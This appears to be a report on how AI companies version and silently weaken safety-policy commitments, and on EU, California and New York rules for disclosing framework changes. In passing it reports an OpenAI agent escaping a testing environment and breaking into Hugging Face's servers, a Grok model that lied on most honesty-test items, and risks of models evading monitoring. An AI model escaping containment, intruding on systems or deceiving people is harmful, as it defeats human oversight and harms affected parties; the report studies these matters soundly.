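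OpenAI's changelog for its Preparedness Framework leaves out some changes. OpenAI had promised that "qualified, independent third-parties" would audit its evaluations. Now it will bring in outside evaluators only if it decides that a deployment "warrants deeper testing", and only "when available and feasible". The changelog's item on governance doesn't mention audits. The changelog also omits the removal of "unknown unknowns" as a category of risk. Mowshowitz thought this a real loss, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another comparison of the old and new versions, welcomed it, arguing that the category had never made sense.

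The same commentary reports that OpenAI had never kept its promises on fine-tuned versions and audits, and it calls the new wording on outside evaluation "weaker but more honest". If that is correct, the edits brought the document closer to what OpenAI was doing. They still belonged in the changelog, because an entry saying that OpenAI no longer promised independent audits would have led people to ask whether any had taken place.

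OpenAI did list some unflattering changes. It recorded that it was giving less priority to safety drills and that the framework would no longer cover persuasion, the risk that a model manipulates people's beliefs. Of the outside experts Goldman and Kahn name, three discuss persuasion and only Adler raises fine-tuned models. One news article is weak evidence, and persuasion is easier to explain to the public than fine-tuning, but a company that reads its press coverage might conclude that changes left off the list get less attention.

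### Anthropic's promise to define the next level

Anthropic weakened one of its promises in two steps. In the first version of its scaling policy, from September 2023, it promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains that the definition was supposed to include both capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the next level. Anthropic would then have known what danger to look for before it built a model that might pose it.

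In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic no longer promised to write the warning-sign tests in advance. Instead, it said it would add capability thresholds for ASL-4 at some point, and would assess any model that needed ASL-3 protections against these "forthcoming" thresholds before deploying it. None of the eleven items in that version's changelog mentions the old promise. One item explains that Anthropic would now argue the case for each model's safety instead of relying on tests specified beforehand, so a careful reader might have inferred that the promise was gone.

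The same document introduced Anthropic's promise to log any differences between versions, so the company arguably fell short of the promise in that version.

Anthropic took the second step on 31 March 2025, when it dropped the promise altogether in version 2.1. It recorded this in the changelog at the back of the PDF but not on the web page. The PDF entry came five and a half months after Anthropic first softened the wording.

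Obsolete published its report seven weeks later, on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision and the old versions on the company's site. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the warning-sign tests were still missing. Both statements were accurate, since Anthropic had originally promised both the thresholds and the tests but had delivered only the thresholds.

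Obsolete also had to correct its article. The change was discussed in a redline linked from Anthropic's page of versions, and a reader pointed out that the PDF changelog recorded it too. The journalist had been investigating this promise and still missed the entry, so most other visitors to the page probably missed it too.

The spokesperson rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could update the policy at any time, because the board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This requirement guards against careless changes, but it doesn't make changes public. According to GovAI, Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards, and version 3.0 no longer refers to them.

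### The end of the pause commitment

In version 3.0 of the scaling policy, from February 2026, Anthropic made a much larger retreat and did not hide it. Version 2.2 opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 drops this language and separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what it recommends to the whole industry.

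The changelog entry was short and did not mention pausing, but Anthropic disclosed the change in other ways, so nobody had to compare two PDFs to discover it. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic said it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause" and cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, called the move away from implied commitments to pause the biggest change in the new version. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the change in a few sentences for general readers.

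People who compared versions of the policy found more changes. GovAI reports that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy, along with references to cyber operations, without giving a reason in the text. Anthropic had also turned protection against theft by hostile states into a recommendation to the industry. It had stopped promising an "affirmative case", a written argument that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels, for models able to do the work of a junior researcher. These smaller changes were easy to overlook because Anthropic announced the main change so prominently.

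Anthropic weakened the pause commitment in October 2024 and never logged the edit. Version 1.0 allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In version 2.0, Anthropic put a much broader exception in a footnote. If a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act.

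In GovAI's view, this footnote made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle. None of the eleven changelog items mentions it. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* printed the old and new wording together, so people who followed such commentaries could see the change. In 2026, some critics complained that Anthropic had let its commitment appear more binding than it was. This omission may have hurt the company more than any other described here, since a sentence in the 2024 changelog would have given it a good answer to those critics.

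### Why a good record doesn't stop a retreat

A version history makes it harder for a developer to hide that it has weakened a commitment, but does little to deter it from doing so. Anthropic had the fullest records of any developer when it dropped the pause commitment, and the reasons it gave had nothing to do with record-keeping. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher notes that two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns.

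A strict, well-documented rule can also put pressure on how a company judges its models. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a slowdown. He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But if a company can't change the policy's text without attracting attention, the easiest thing to adjust is the test results, which a changelog doesn't cover.

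GovAI describes three options Anthropic had. It could keep the commitment and pause when necessary, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the commitment and rely on the footnote whenever a rival was less careful, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. GovAI prefers the last option, as does Mowshowitz, who argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that officially breaking commitments shows "higher integrity than silently breaking them later", and is especially preferable to changing the policy quietly just before a release.

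Requiring companies only to announce changes arguably sets the bar too low, because a commitment means little if a company can drop it by saying so. GovAI partly shares this concern. Anthropic added risk reports in its update, but GovAI fears that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

Good records did affect how people judged the retreat. GovAI's first reaction was "rather negative", but it became more positive after studying the text, partly because it could confirm that all the existing protections remained. A company therefore has something to gain from making its policies easy to compare when it can defend a change, but less to gain when it can't, which is when outsiders most need the records.

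### GPT-5.3-Codex and new readings of old words

A company can also weaken a promise without editing anything. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. That rating brings extra requirements under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the company and its critics disagree about which ones.

In the framework's table of safeguards and risks, OpenAI requires protections "against misalignment" (a model causing severe harm on its own initiative) for "large-scale internal deployment" at a High cybersecurity rating. It attaches no conditions to this requirement. In the neighbouring column, on risks, OpenAI warns that such a model could get around the company's own monitoring "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which is the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

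OpenAI said in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards". Gallagher reports that on page 29 it acknowledged that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. In its defence, OpenAI said that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It added that it had no robust way to evaluate that capability. Mowshowitz and Adler both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

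Commentaries from April 2025, ten months before anyone had a stake in the answer, show that OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity after the fact. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says in a footnote that the safeguards might apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy, and that "it's not clear". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz read the table literally and wrote that a High cybersecurity rating triggered the misalignment requirements.

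The critics still seem to have the better argument. The framework lists several ways to meet the misalignment standard, including showing that the model lacks autonomous capability. According to the critics, OpenAI could have used this option for GPT-5.3-Codex only with evidence that the model could not act autonomously. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the safeguards only after somebody shows that the model can. Since OpenAI says it cannot measure the capability robustly, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof.

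No version history could have recorded this, because the wording had not changed. Archived copies help in such a dispute because everyone can quote the text that applied in February 2026. But if OpenAI writes the condition into a later version, it can plausibly log the edit as a clarification, and readers of the log would not learn that the company had already released a model under the disputed reading.

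xAI made a similar move in August 2025. Its framework barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher treats this as ignoring the rule and not as reinterpreting it. From outside the company, it is hard to tell the two apart.

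### What each kind of record catches

The table shows whether each practice described so far prevents, exposes or misses seven ways a record can fail. "Prevents" means the failure cannot happen while the company follows the practice. "Exposes" means a reader who looks can discover the failure, and "misses" means the practice gives no sign of it.

| Failure | Changelog | Redline | Archived copies | Git repository | Outsiders' copies |
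|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit outside any log | Misses | Misses | Exposes, if the company saved both texts | Exposes | Exposes |
| New text under an old version number | Misses | Misses | Misses, if the new file replaces the old one | Exposes | Exposes |
| Vague entry | Misses | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes |
| Omitted weakening | Misses | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes | Exposes |
| Deleted old copy | Exposes the gap, not the lost words | Exposes the words that changed | Prevents | Prevents, unless the owner rewrites the history | Exposes |
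| Promise moved to another document | Exposes, if the entry names the new document | Exposes the deletion only | Exposes the deletion only | Exposes the whole move, if it holds both documents | Exposes, if they cover both documents |
| New reading of unchanged words | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |

The word "prevents" appears only in the row about deleted copies. In the other rows, detection depends on a reader checking the records. Changelogs are the easiest records to read, but they have the most misses. Redlines do badly in the first two rows because a company makes one only for a revision it has decided to announce.

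Most of the rows have real examples. Anthropic's commitments page has been edited several times without a log entry, and OpenAI's archive of usage policies seems to lack everything before January 2025, including the text with the military ban. But the developers' records and critics' reports discussed here contain no confirmed case of a policy's text changing while its version number stayed the same. The closest examples are pages without version numbers, such as the copy of Anthropic's commitments page that was edited without a change to its date. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak reassurance, because readers have no reason to compare files that have the same version number.

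Anthropic has also changed a policy's label after publishing it. The cover of its October 2024 scaling policy has an effective date but no version number, and its changelog called the text "RSP-2024". By March 2025, Anthropic had relabelled the entry "RSP v2.0". The change did no harm, but it shows that some version numbers in a tidy series may have been assigned later.

In its April 2025 changelog, OpenAI said it would now address persuasion through the Model Spec, the usage policies' bans on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Readers could see where the promise had moved, but its content had also changed. OpenAI used to assess models for persuasion before releasing them, and now it mainly restricts what customers may do and watches for violations afterwards. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn found this reasonable, because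 persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. Because of the move, any later change to the ban on campaigning will appear in the usage policies' changelog, where OpenAI has often summed up a year's changes in a single sentence.

In a less obvious case, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy a California law on safety frameworks shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the scaling policy, with tiers of risk but no binding measures attached to them. Publishing it required no change to the scaling policy, so the policy's changelog had nothing to record. Yet anyone who assumed that the scaling policy's detailed promises were the legally enforceable ones was now mistaken.

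### What outside monitors add

The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard tracks changes to the major AI companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. People read the policies, decide which changes matter and ask the companies about them, which a service that only compares texts automatically does not do.

Their questions can reveal things that comparing policy texts would not. In February 2026, Google released an updated Deep Think mode for its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's safety framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, a Google spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had done further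 safety evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. This is still an inference, but there would be no official statement to check it against if nobody had asked.

Monitors also keep copies that a developer cannot alter, but only from the day they start monitoring. ConductAtlas has identified each copy of OpenAI's usage policies by a fingerprint since May 2026, which is too late to record the change to the military ban. Only paying customers can see its side-by-side comparisons, so the public can see that a text changed but not how.

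Neither service has any authority over the companies. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex before a model ships. Monitors can also have their own leanings. The Midas Project, for example, wants stricter rules for AI companies, and its judgements about violations deserve as much scrutiny as a company's claim to have only clarified its policy.

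A news site, a former employee and a newsletter brought the three omission cases to light, and no specialised monitor appears to have reported any of them first. Each already had a reason to care about one particular promise, and it would be unwise to assume that every clause of every policy has such a reader.

### Edits that nobody caught

All of this evidence comes from edits that somebody noticed. These may be a small minority, as with the altered journal articles that Aquarius and colleagues counted. The two omissions at OpenAI were noticed within one or two days, but the average time could be much longer, because it can't include edits that nobody has noticed yet.

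The known cases are also a poor guide to which companies behave worst. All three omissions come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have unusually detailed records and many attentive readers. If a developer with no changelog, only a "last modified" line, had dropped a similar promise, critics would have had no summary of changes to compare with the new text, and perhaps no old text either.

Deterrence is even harder to observe. Suppose an employee proposes deleting an awkward clause, but leaves it in after a colleague points out that readers will see the deletion in the redline. The record has prevented a silent edit, but nobody outside the company will know.

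OpenAI keeps its Model Spec on GitHub, but not its usage policies. It revised both in October 2026. In the Spec's changelog, it stated precisely that one principle had moved to a level that users can override. In the changelog for the usage policies, it omitted a new power to exempt chosen partners from the rules. People may write more candid entries when they know that anyone can run a diff. But the two documents also have different readers and probably different authors, and either difference could explain the contrast.

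Anthropic's records suggest the same thing, and are just as inconclusive. In April 2026 it promised to log every change both on the web page and in the PDF, and the entries for its next two revisions were nearly identical in the two places. But those revisions were small, and small revisions are easy to describe consistently. Better evidence would have to come from inside a company, such as a count of the proposed edits that staff withdrew or reworded once they had to write a log entry. No developer is known to have published such a count.

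## What do laws and official codes require?

Until recently, developers explained changes to their safety frameworks only voluntarily. Three sets of rules now call for such explanations: a code of practice under the EU's AI Act, a California law known as SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). None of the first three requires a developer to show the public what a framework used to say.

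### The EU's changelog, mostly for regulators

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the Code of Practice describes one way to do so. Signing the code is voluntary, and the European Commission says its safety chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) calls for each signatory to adopt a safety framework and keep it up to date. Under Measure 1.3, every update needs a changelog describing "how and why" the framework changed, along with a version number and the date of the change. This applies to all updates, so signatories can't leave out minor edits.

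Signatories also have to reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident casts doubt on a framework. The assessment has to list the times the company did not follow its framework and explain why. Anthropic volunteered a similar list of four shortfalls in October 2024.

Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, unredacted access to the framework and to each update within five business days of the company confirming it. If the Office keeps what it receives, it will have a complete series of versions, and its staff can compare any two to see what changed, even when the changelog entry is vague.

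The public is entitled to much less. Under Measure 10.2, signatories have to publish a summarised version of the framework and its updates only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A signatory doesn't have to publish even a summary if all its models count as "similarly safe or safer", which roughly means they pose no more risk than models already on the market.

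Measure 10.2 also does not mention the changelog. A signatory could write a candid changelog, send it to the AI Office and publish a new summary without it. Readers of the company's site would not learn what had changed, so the edit would still be silent in the sense used here, even though the AI Office knew about it.

The Code has a similar rule for model reports, which document the risks of individual models. Each updated report needs its own changelog, version number and date. Signatories generally have to update the reports for their most capable models every six months. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it has to finish the update before releasing the change. These changelogs could therefore record changes to the model itself, which no policy log can do. They also go to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most.

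### Thirty days in California

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its rules on frameworks apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), such a company must publish a "frontier AI framework", comply with it and review it at least once a year. If the company makes a "material modification", it must "clearly and conspicuously publish" the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

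Developers often give no justification for changes in their own logs, or only a phrase, as Anthropic did for the revised weapons threshold in version 3.3 of its scaling policy. But SB 53 does not require a list of changes, the old wording, a version number or a date. A company that rewrote its whole framework could perhaps comply with a few paragraphs on why the rewrite was necessary, without mentioning the promises it had dropped.

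The 30 days also allow a gap between a change and its publication. Suppose the hypothetical developer described earlier decides on 3 March to test only before "major releases", then ships a small, untested update on 20 March. It has until 2 April to publish the new rule. The Attorney General could argue that the developer still had to comply with the published text on 20 March. The developer could reply that it had already modified its framework and that the law gave it 30 days to publish the change. Anthropic's voluntary promise to publish each new version on or before its effective date rules out this argument.

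SB 53 has one rule about keeping old material. Companies may redact a published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Oddly, this clause does not require a company to keep a superseded framework that it published in full.

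The law also forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This provision may matter more for silent edits. If a company's changelog described the removal of a safety test as a clarification, the Attorney General could plausibly treat the entry as misleading. The provision would be harder to use against a company that wrote nothing about the change.

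### New York's deleted records clause

New York's legislature originally wanted companies to keep a history of their frameworks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) required a large developer to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol, "including records and dates of any updates or revisions", for as long as it deployed the model, plus five years. The state's attorney general and its emergency services division could ask to see the protocol, with only the redactions that federal law required.

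The final law omits the duty to keep dated revisions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and according to the law firm Davis Polk, she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier article and replaces it with one that closely follows SB 53, including its 30-day rule, its duty to justify material modifications and its five-year rule for redacted information.

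New York probably dropped the records clause because it adopted California's wording, which never had an equivalent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", but that is a less likely reason, since the clause specified what companies had to keep and for how long.

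The original bill also prohibited knowingly making materially misleading "omissions" in or about the required documents, but the amended version prohibits only misleading statements. The older wording would have fitted the 2024 and 2025 cases better, because the usual problem was that a changelog didn't mention that a promise had been weakened.

The amendment also improved the bill by adding a 30-day deadline for publishing a modified protocol and requiring a justification. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services may write rules, and the law allows it to consider extra publication requirements and to have companies send it their frameworks. The office could use this power to build its own archive, or perhaps to restore the lost duty.

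| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which changes count | Any update | Material modifications | Material modifications |
| What the company must write | Changelog with reasons, version number, date | Justification | Justification |
| Who gets the full text | AI Office | The public, apart from redactions | The public, apart from redactions |
| Deadline | Five business days after confirmation | 30 days | 30 days |
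| Old versions | No public archive | Redacted information kept for five years | Redacted information kept for five years |

### Changes that no rule covers

Neither state law defines "material". In US securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and a court might adapt that test. But it is unclear whose judgement would replace the investor's. A security specialist, a member of the public and a company lawyer could easily disagree about whether the change Anthropic made to the footnote in version 2.2 was material.

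The company first decides whether a change is material, and if it decides the change is not, it has no legal duty to publish anything that would reveal it. California's Department of Technology must review some of the law's definitions every year, but only those that determine which models and companies the law covers. New York could settle what counts as a material change more easily, through its rule-making power.

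None of the three regimes requires a redline or public access to old versions. Most of the documents compared here also fall outside the rules, and no regime requires a changelog for usage policies, behaviour specifications or pages of commitments. Under these rules, OpenAI could again delete a ban on military use from its usage policies, and Google could remove another promise from its AI principles, without having to explain either change.

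Both state laws touch on usage policies by requiring a company to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. The report must include "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". A series of these reports could serve as a rough record of usage rules, but each report may be part of a longer document about the model, and a change to the usage rules alone does not require a new report. If a company released models in March and September, and added and then removed a restriction in between, neither report would show it.

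### Separate frameworks for compliance

Anthropic and OpenAI have each responded to the new rules by writing a second framework and keeping its voluntary one. Anthropic's second framework is the Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI's, from May 2026, is the Frontier Governance Framework.

OpenAI says the new document should meet "baseline legal requirements", while the Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach, including practices that go further than the law. OpenAI adds that this older framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power. Dario Amodei gave flexibility as Anthropic's reason.

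The laws also give companies a financial reason to keep voluntary commitments separate from the frameworks the laws require. California and New York can both penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, so each additional promise in it creates a legal risk. If a legal framework had contained the testing deadline that Anthropic once missed by three days, the delay might have been a violation, although the size of any penalty depends on severity. A company might well respond by making fewer or less precise promises. Keeping ambitious targets in a voluntary document partly avoids this.

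Critics object that the law then doesn't cover the detailed promises. Gallagher's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework is thin also applies to parts of OpenAI's document, which says the company implements "appropriate" safety mitigations and "may" seek input from external experts. The document's firmest promise is that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable.

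OpenAI's compliance framework, which California can enforce, is broader than its voluntary Preparedness Framework in at least one area. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but the newer compliance framework covers "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

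OpenAI has promised a changelog for its compliance framework, in which it must justify each material update. Its legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are needed. Material updates then go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. These rules are more definite than the one-off list of changes that OpenAI attached to the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, which left out several promises that OpenAI had weakened.

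Anthropic's scaling policy, by contrast, has a stricter update rule than SB 53. It covers every change and allows no delay, but Anthropic's board could change the rule.

OpenAI's document has two legal functions, which makes its history harder to interpret. It is the company's framework under SB 53, but under the EU Code it is only the "publicly available summary" of a safety framework. The full EU version could therefore change while the summary stays the same. OpenAI promises to log only material updates, although the Code calls for a changelog with every update. It may be recording the smaller ones in the version that the AI Office sees.

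If Anthropic's scaling policy had been its legal framework when the company rewrote it in February 2026, removing the commitment to pause would almost certainly have been a material modification, and Anthropic would have had to publish a justification within 30 days. Anthropic gave its reasons for that change anyway, so the law would have added little. It might have added more for smaller changes, such as the unexplained removal of radiological and nuclear risks.

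A company may not be able to choose which of its documents the law applies to. SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Preparedness Framework and the scaling policy both seem to fit this definition. OpenAI writes that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", and its compliance framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployments. If OpenAI rewrote that appendix, the Attorney General could argue that the company had modified the framework that SB 53 requires. OpenAI would presumably answer that the law requires one framework and that the company has already identified which document that is.

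OpenAI announced its compliance framework almost five months after SB 53 took effect. If the Preparedness Framework was its legal framework until then, the February dispute over the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a possible breach of state law as well as a possible broken promise.

New York may require more detailed frameworks than California does. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, from risk thresholds to internal governance, while the amended RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats the necessary level of detail as one of the choices California still has to make in implementing SB 53. If regulators require more detail, more of a company's promises will come under the rules on material modifications.

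The ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk also covers statements outside the compliance framework, so it could apply to a claim in a voluntary scaling policy or a blog post. But it would not require a company to announce that it had withdrawn a promise.

### Penalties and enforcement

In California, only the Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty under the framework rules, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies the rules cover, which have revenue of $500 million. New York's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original RAISE bill set these limits at $10 million and $30 million, and would also have let the attorney general seek a court order against a company.

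The EU's maximum fine is much higher. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. The fine would be for breaching the Act, since the Code is voluntary. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for models already on the market.

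Outsiders who notice that a developer has changed its framework without publishing the change can't sue under the framework rules. New York's amended RAISE Act expressly creates no private right of action, and a watchdog in California would have to persuade the Attorney General to act. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and a material change that the company never published could count as one. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to Davis Polk.

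No regulator is known to have penalised a developer for failing to publish or justify a change to its framework. The most important case so far is a security incident from July 2026, in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack. Most of the incidents that companies must report under the law involve death, injury or catastrophic damage.

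California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, investigated anyway. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in late September and said the department was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and its promises about safety and security deceptive. He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits it made from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

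The deception claim depends on what OpenAI had promised and when. Bonta can demand old drafts and internal records from the company, but researchers and journalists have only the texts that OpenAI or someone else has kept public. Because OpenAI's compliance framework is undated, they would need other evidence of which text was online in July.

### Federal challenges to state laws

The state rules may not last. About a week before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365 to check what it calls "the most onerous and excessive" state AI laws, partly through lawsuits. The US Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a 9 January memo following up on the order, repeats the president's complaint that state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes".

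In April 2026, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that this was the only state law the order had named. The intervention appears to be the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. Colorado's law is mainly about discrimination by automated systems, so the case is a poor guide to how a court would treat a duty to publish safety frameworks.

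Congress threatens the state rules more directly. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a June House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws while letting the federal government block unsafe models. That power would be far stronger than anything in SB 53, but it would not necessarily require developers to publish and explain changes to their safety frameworks.

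By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress preempted it without enacting an equivalent rule, OpenAI's compliance framework would still include the promise to publish a changelog within 30 days, but California could no longer enforce the promise. OpenAI could then freely remove it.

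## What would a dated public history for every safety policy involve?

Nobody seems to have proposed that AI developers keep a dated public history of every policy that bears on safety, though several people have asked for parts of one. Most of the parts already exist, some at AI companies and others in fields that have tracked changes to documents for longer.

### The nearest proposals

The closest proposal comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which assessed twelve companies' frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the assessment, so the researchers could compare versions. They found weaker commitments in both revisions, without a clear justification. They write that without changelogs and reasons, outsiders "cannot easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from weakening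 of commitments". They think this matters most when a company changes its framework close to a big release, and they cite Anthropic's public reasoning about version 3.0 as evidence that a company can explain why it weakened its commitments.

Still, they say only that such logs "could help". Their study also covers only safety frameworks, so it would not include changes to usage policies, such as OpenAI's deletion of its military ban.

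The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, is more specific about two other kinds of text. A behaviour specification should ideally have "a tracked version history with dates". For system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model in its own products, full transparency includes keeping version histories and explaining the main design decisions.

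Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes a law under which the largest developers would have to publish their safety frameworks and certify that they are following them, with legal penalties for lying about it. One stated benefit is that companies could no longer withdraw these disclosures as models become more powerful. A company could still replace the text, however, because the proposal does not include a requirement to keep old versions, and the framework would sit on a website "registered to and maintained by the AI company". Anthropic was already doing more than this when it wrote the proposal, since its own site had the old versions of its scaling policy.

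Gallagher identifies three gaps in current law, one of which is that nothing prevents developers from weakening their commitments. She proposes that an independent body write the rules, like the nonprofit board that sets American accounting standards under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). She acknowledges the policy writer Dean Ball's argument that AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to write the best technical standards into law. Record-keeping largely avoids that problem, because a rule that old versions must stay online would not need to change as models do.

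### Do scoring schemes reward change records?

The Future of Life Institute found detailed behaviour specifications at only two of the nine companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and it lists dated versions for both. Meta has promised to publish a specification.

Two companies also publish system prompts. Anthropic has published those for its apps since August 2024 and has promised to log changes, though the programmer Simon Willison found that they omit the descriptions of the model's tools. xAI began publishing its prompts on GitHub in 2025, after two unauthorised changes, one of which led its model Grok to make racially charged statements. When the institute collected its evidence in mid-2026, xAI had not updated the repository since December 2025.

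These findings are hard to see in the grades. The institute's reviewers give one grade for all ten indicators of information sharing, with no fixed weights. Google DeepMind published neither a detailed specification nor its system prompts, yet it received a B-, the same grade as OpenAI. xAI received a D. A company could not tell from these results how much a version history counted toward the grade, and might reasonably conclude that it counted very little.

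SaferAI's scheme has 65 criteria with fixed weights. The three on transparency cover whether a company reports its risks, describes its governance, and shares information with governments and other companies. Together they make up 5% of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total score, so they count for 1.25% overall. If SaferAI added a fourth criterion for version histories and split that weight equally, a perfect record would earn a company about 0.3% of the total score. A separate criterion on risk culture counts "continuous updates of the framework" as a good sign but doesn't require a record of them.

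The scheme penalises weakening, and Stelling and colleagues lowered several of Google DeepMind's and xAI's scores after the revisions. But they score what a framework commits a company to, so a company loses the same marks whether it announces the weakening or hides it. It loses no marks for a hidden change that the reviewers miss.

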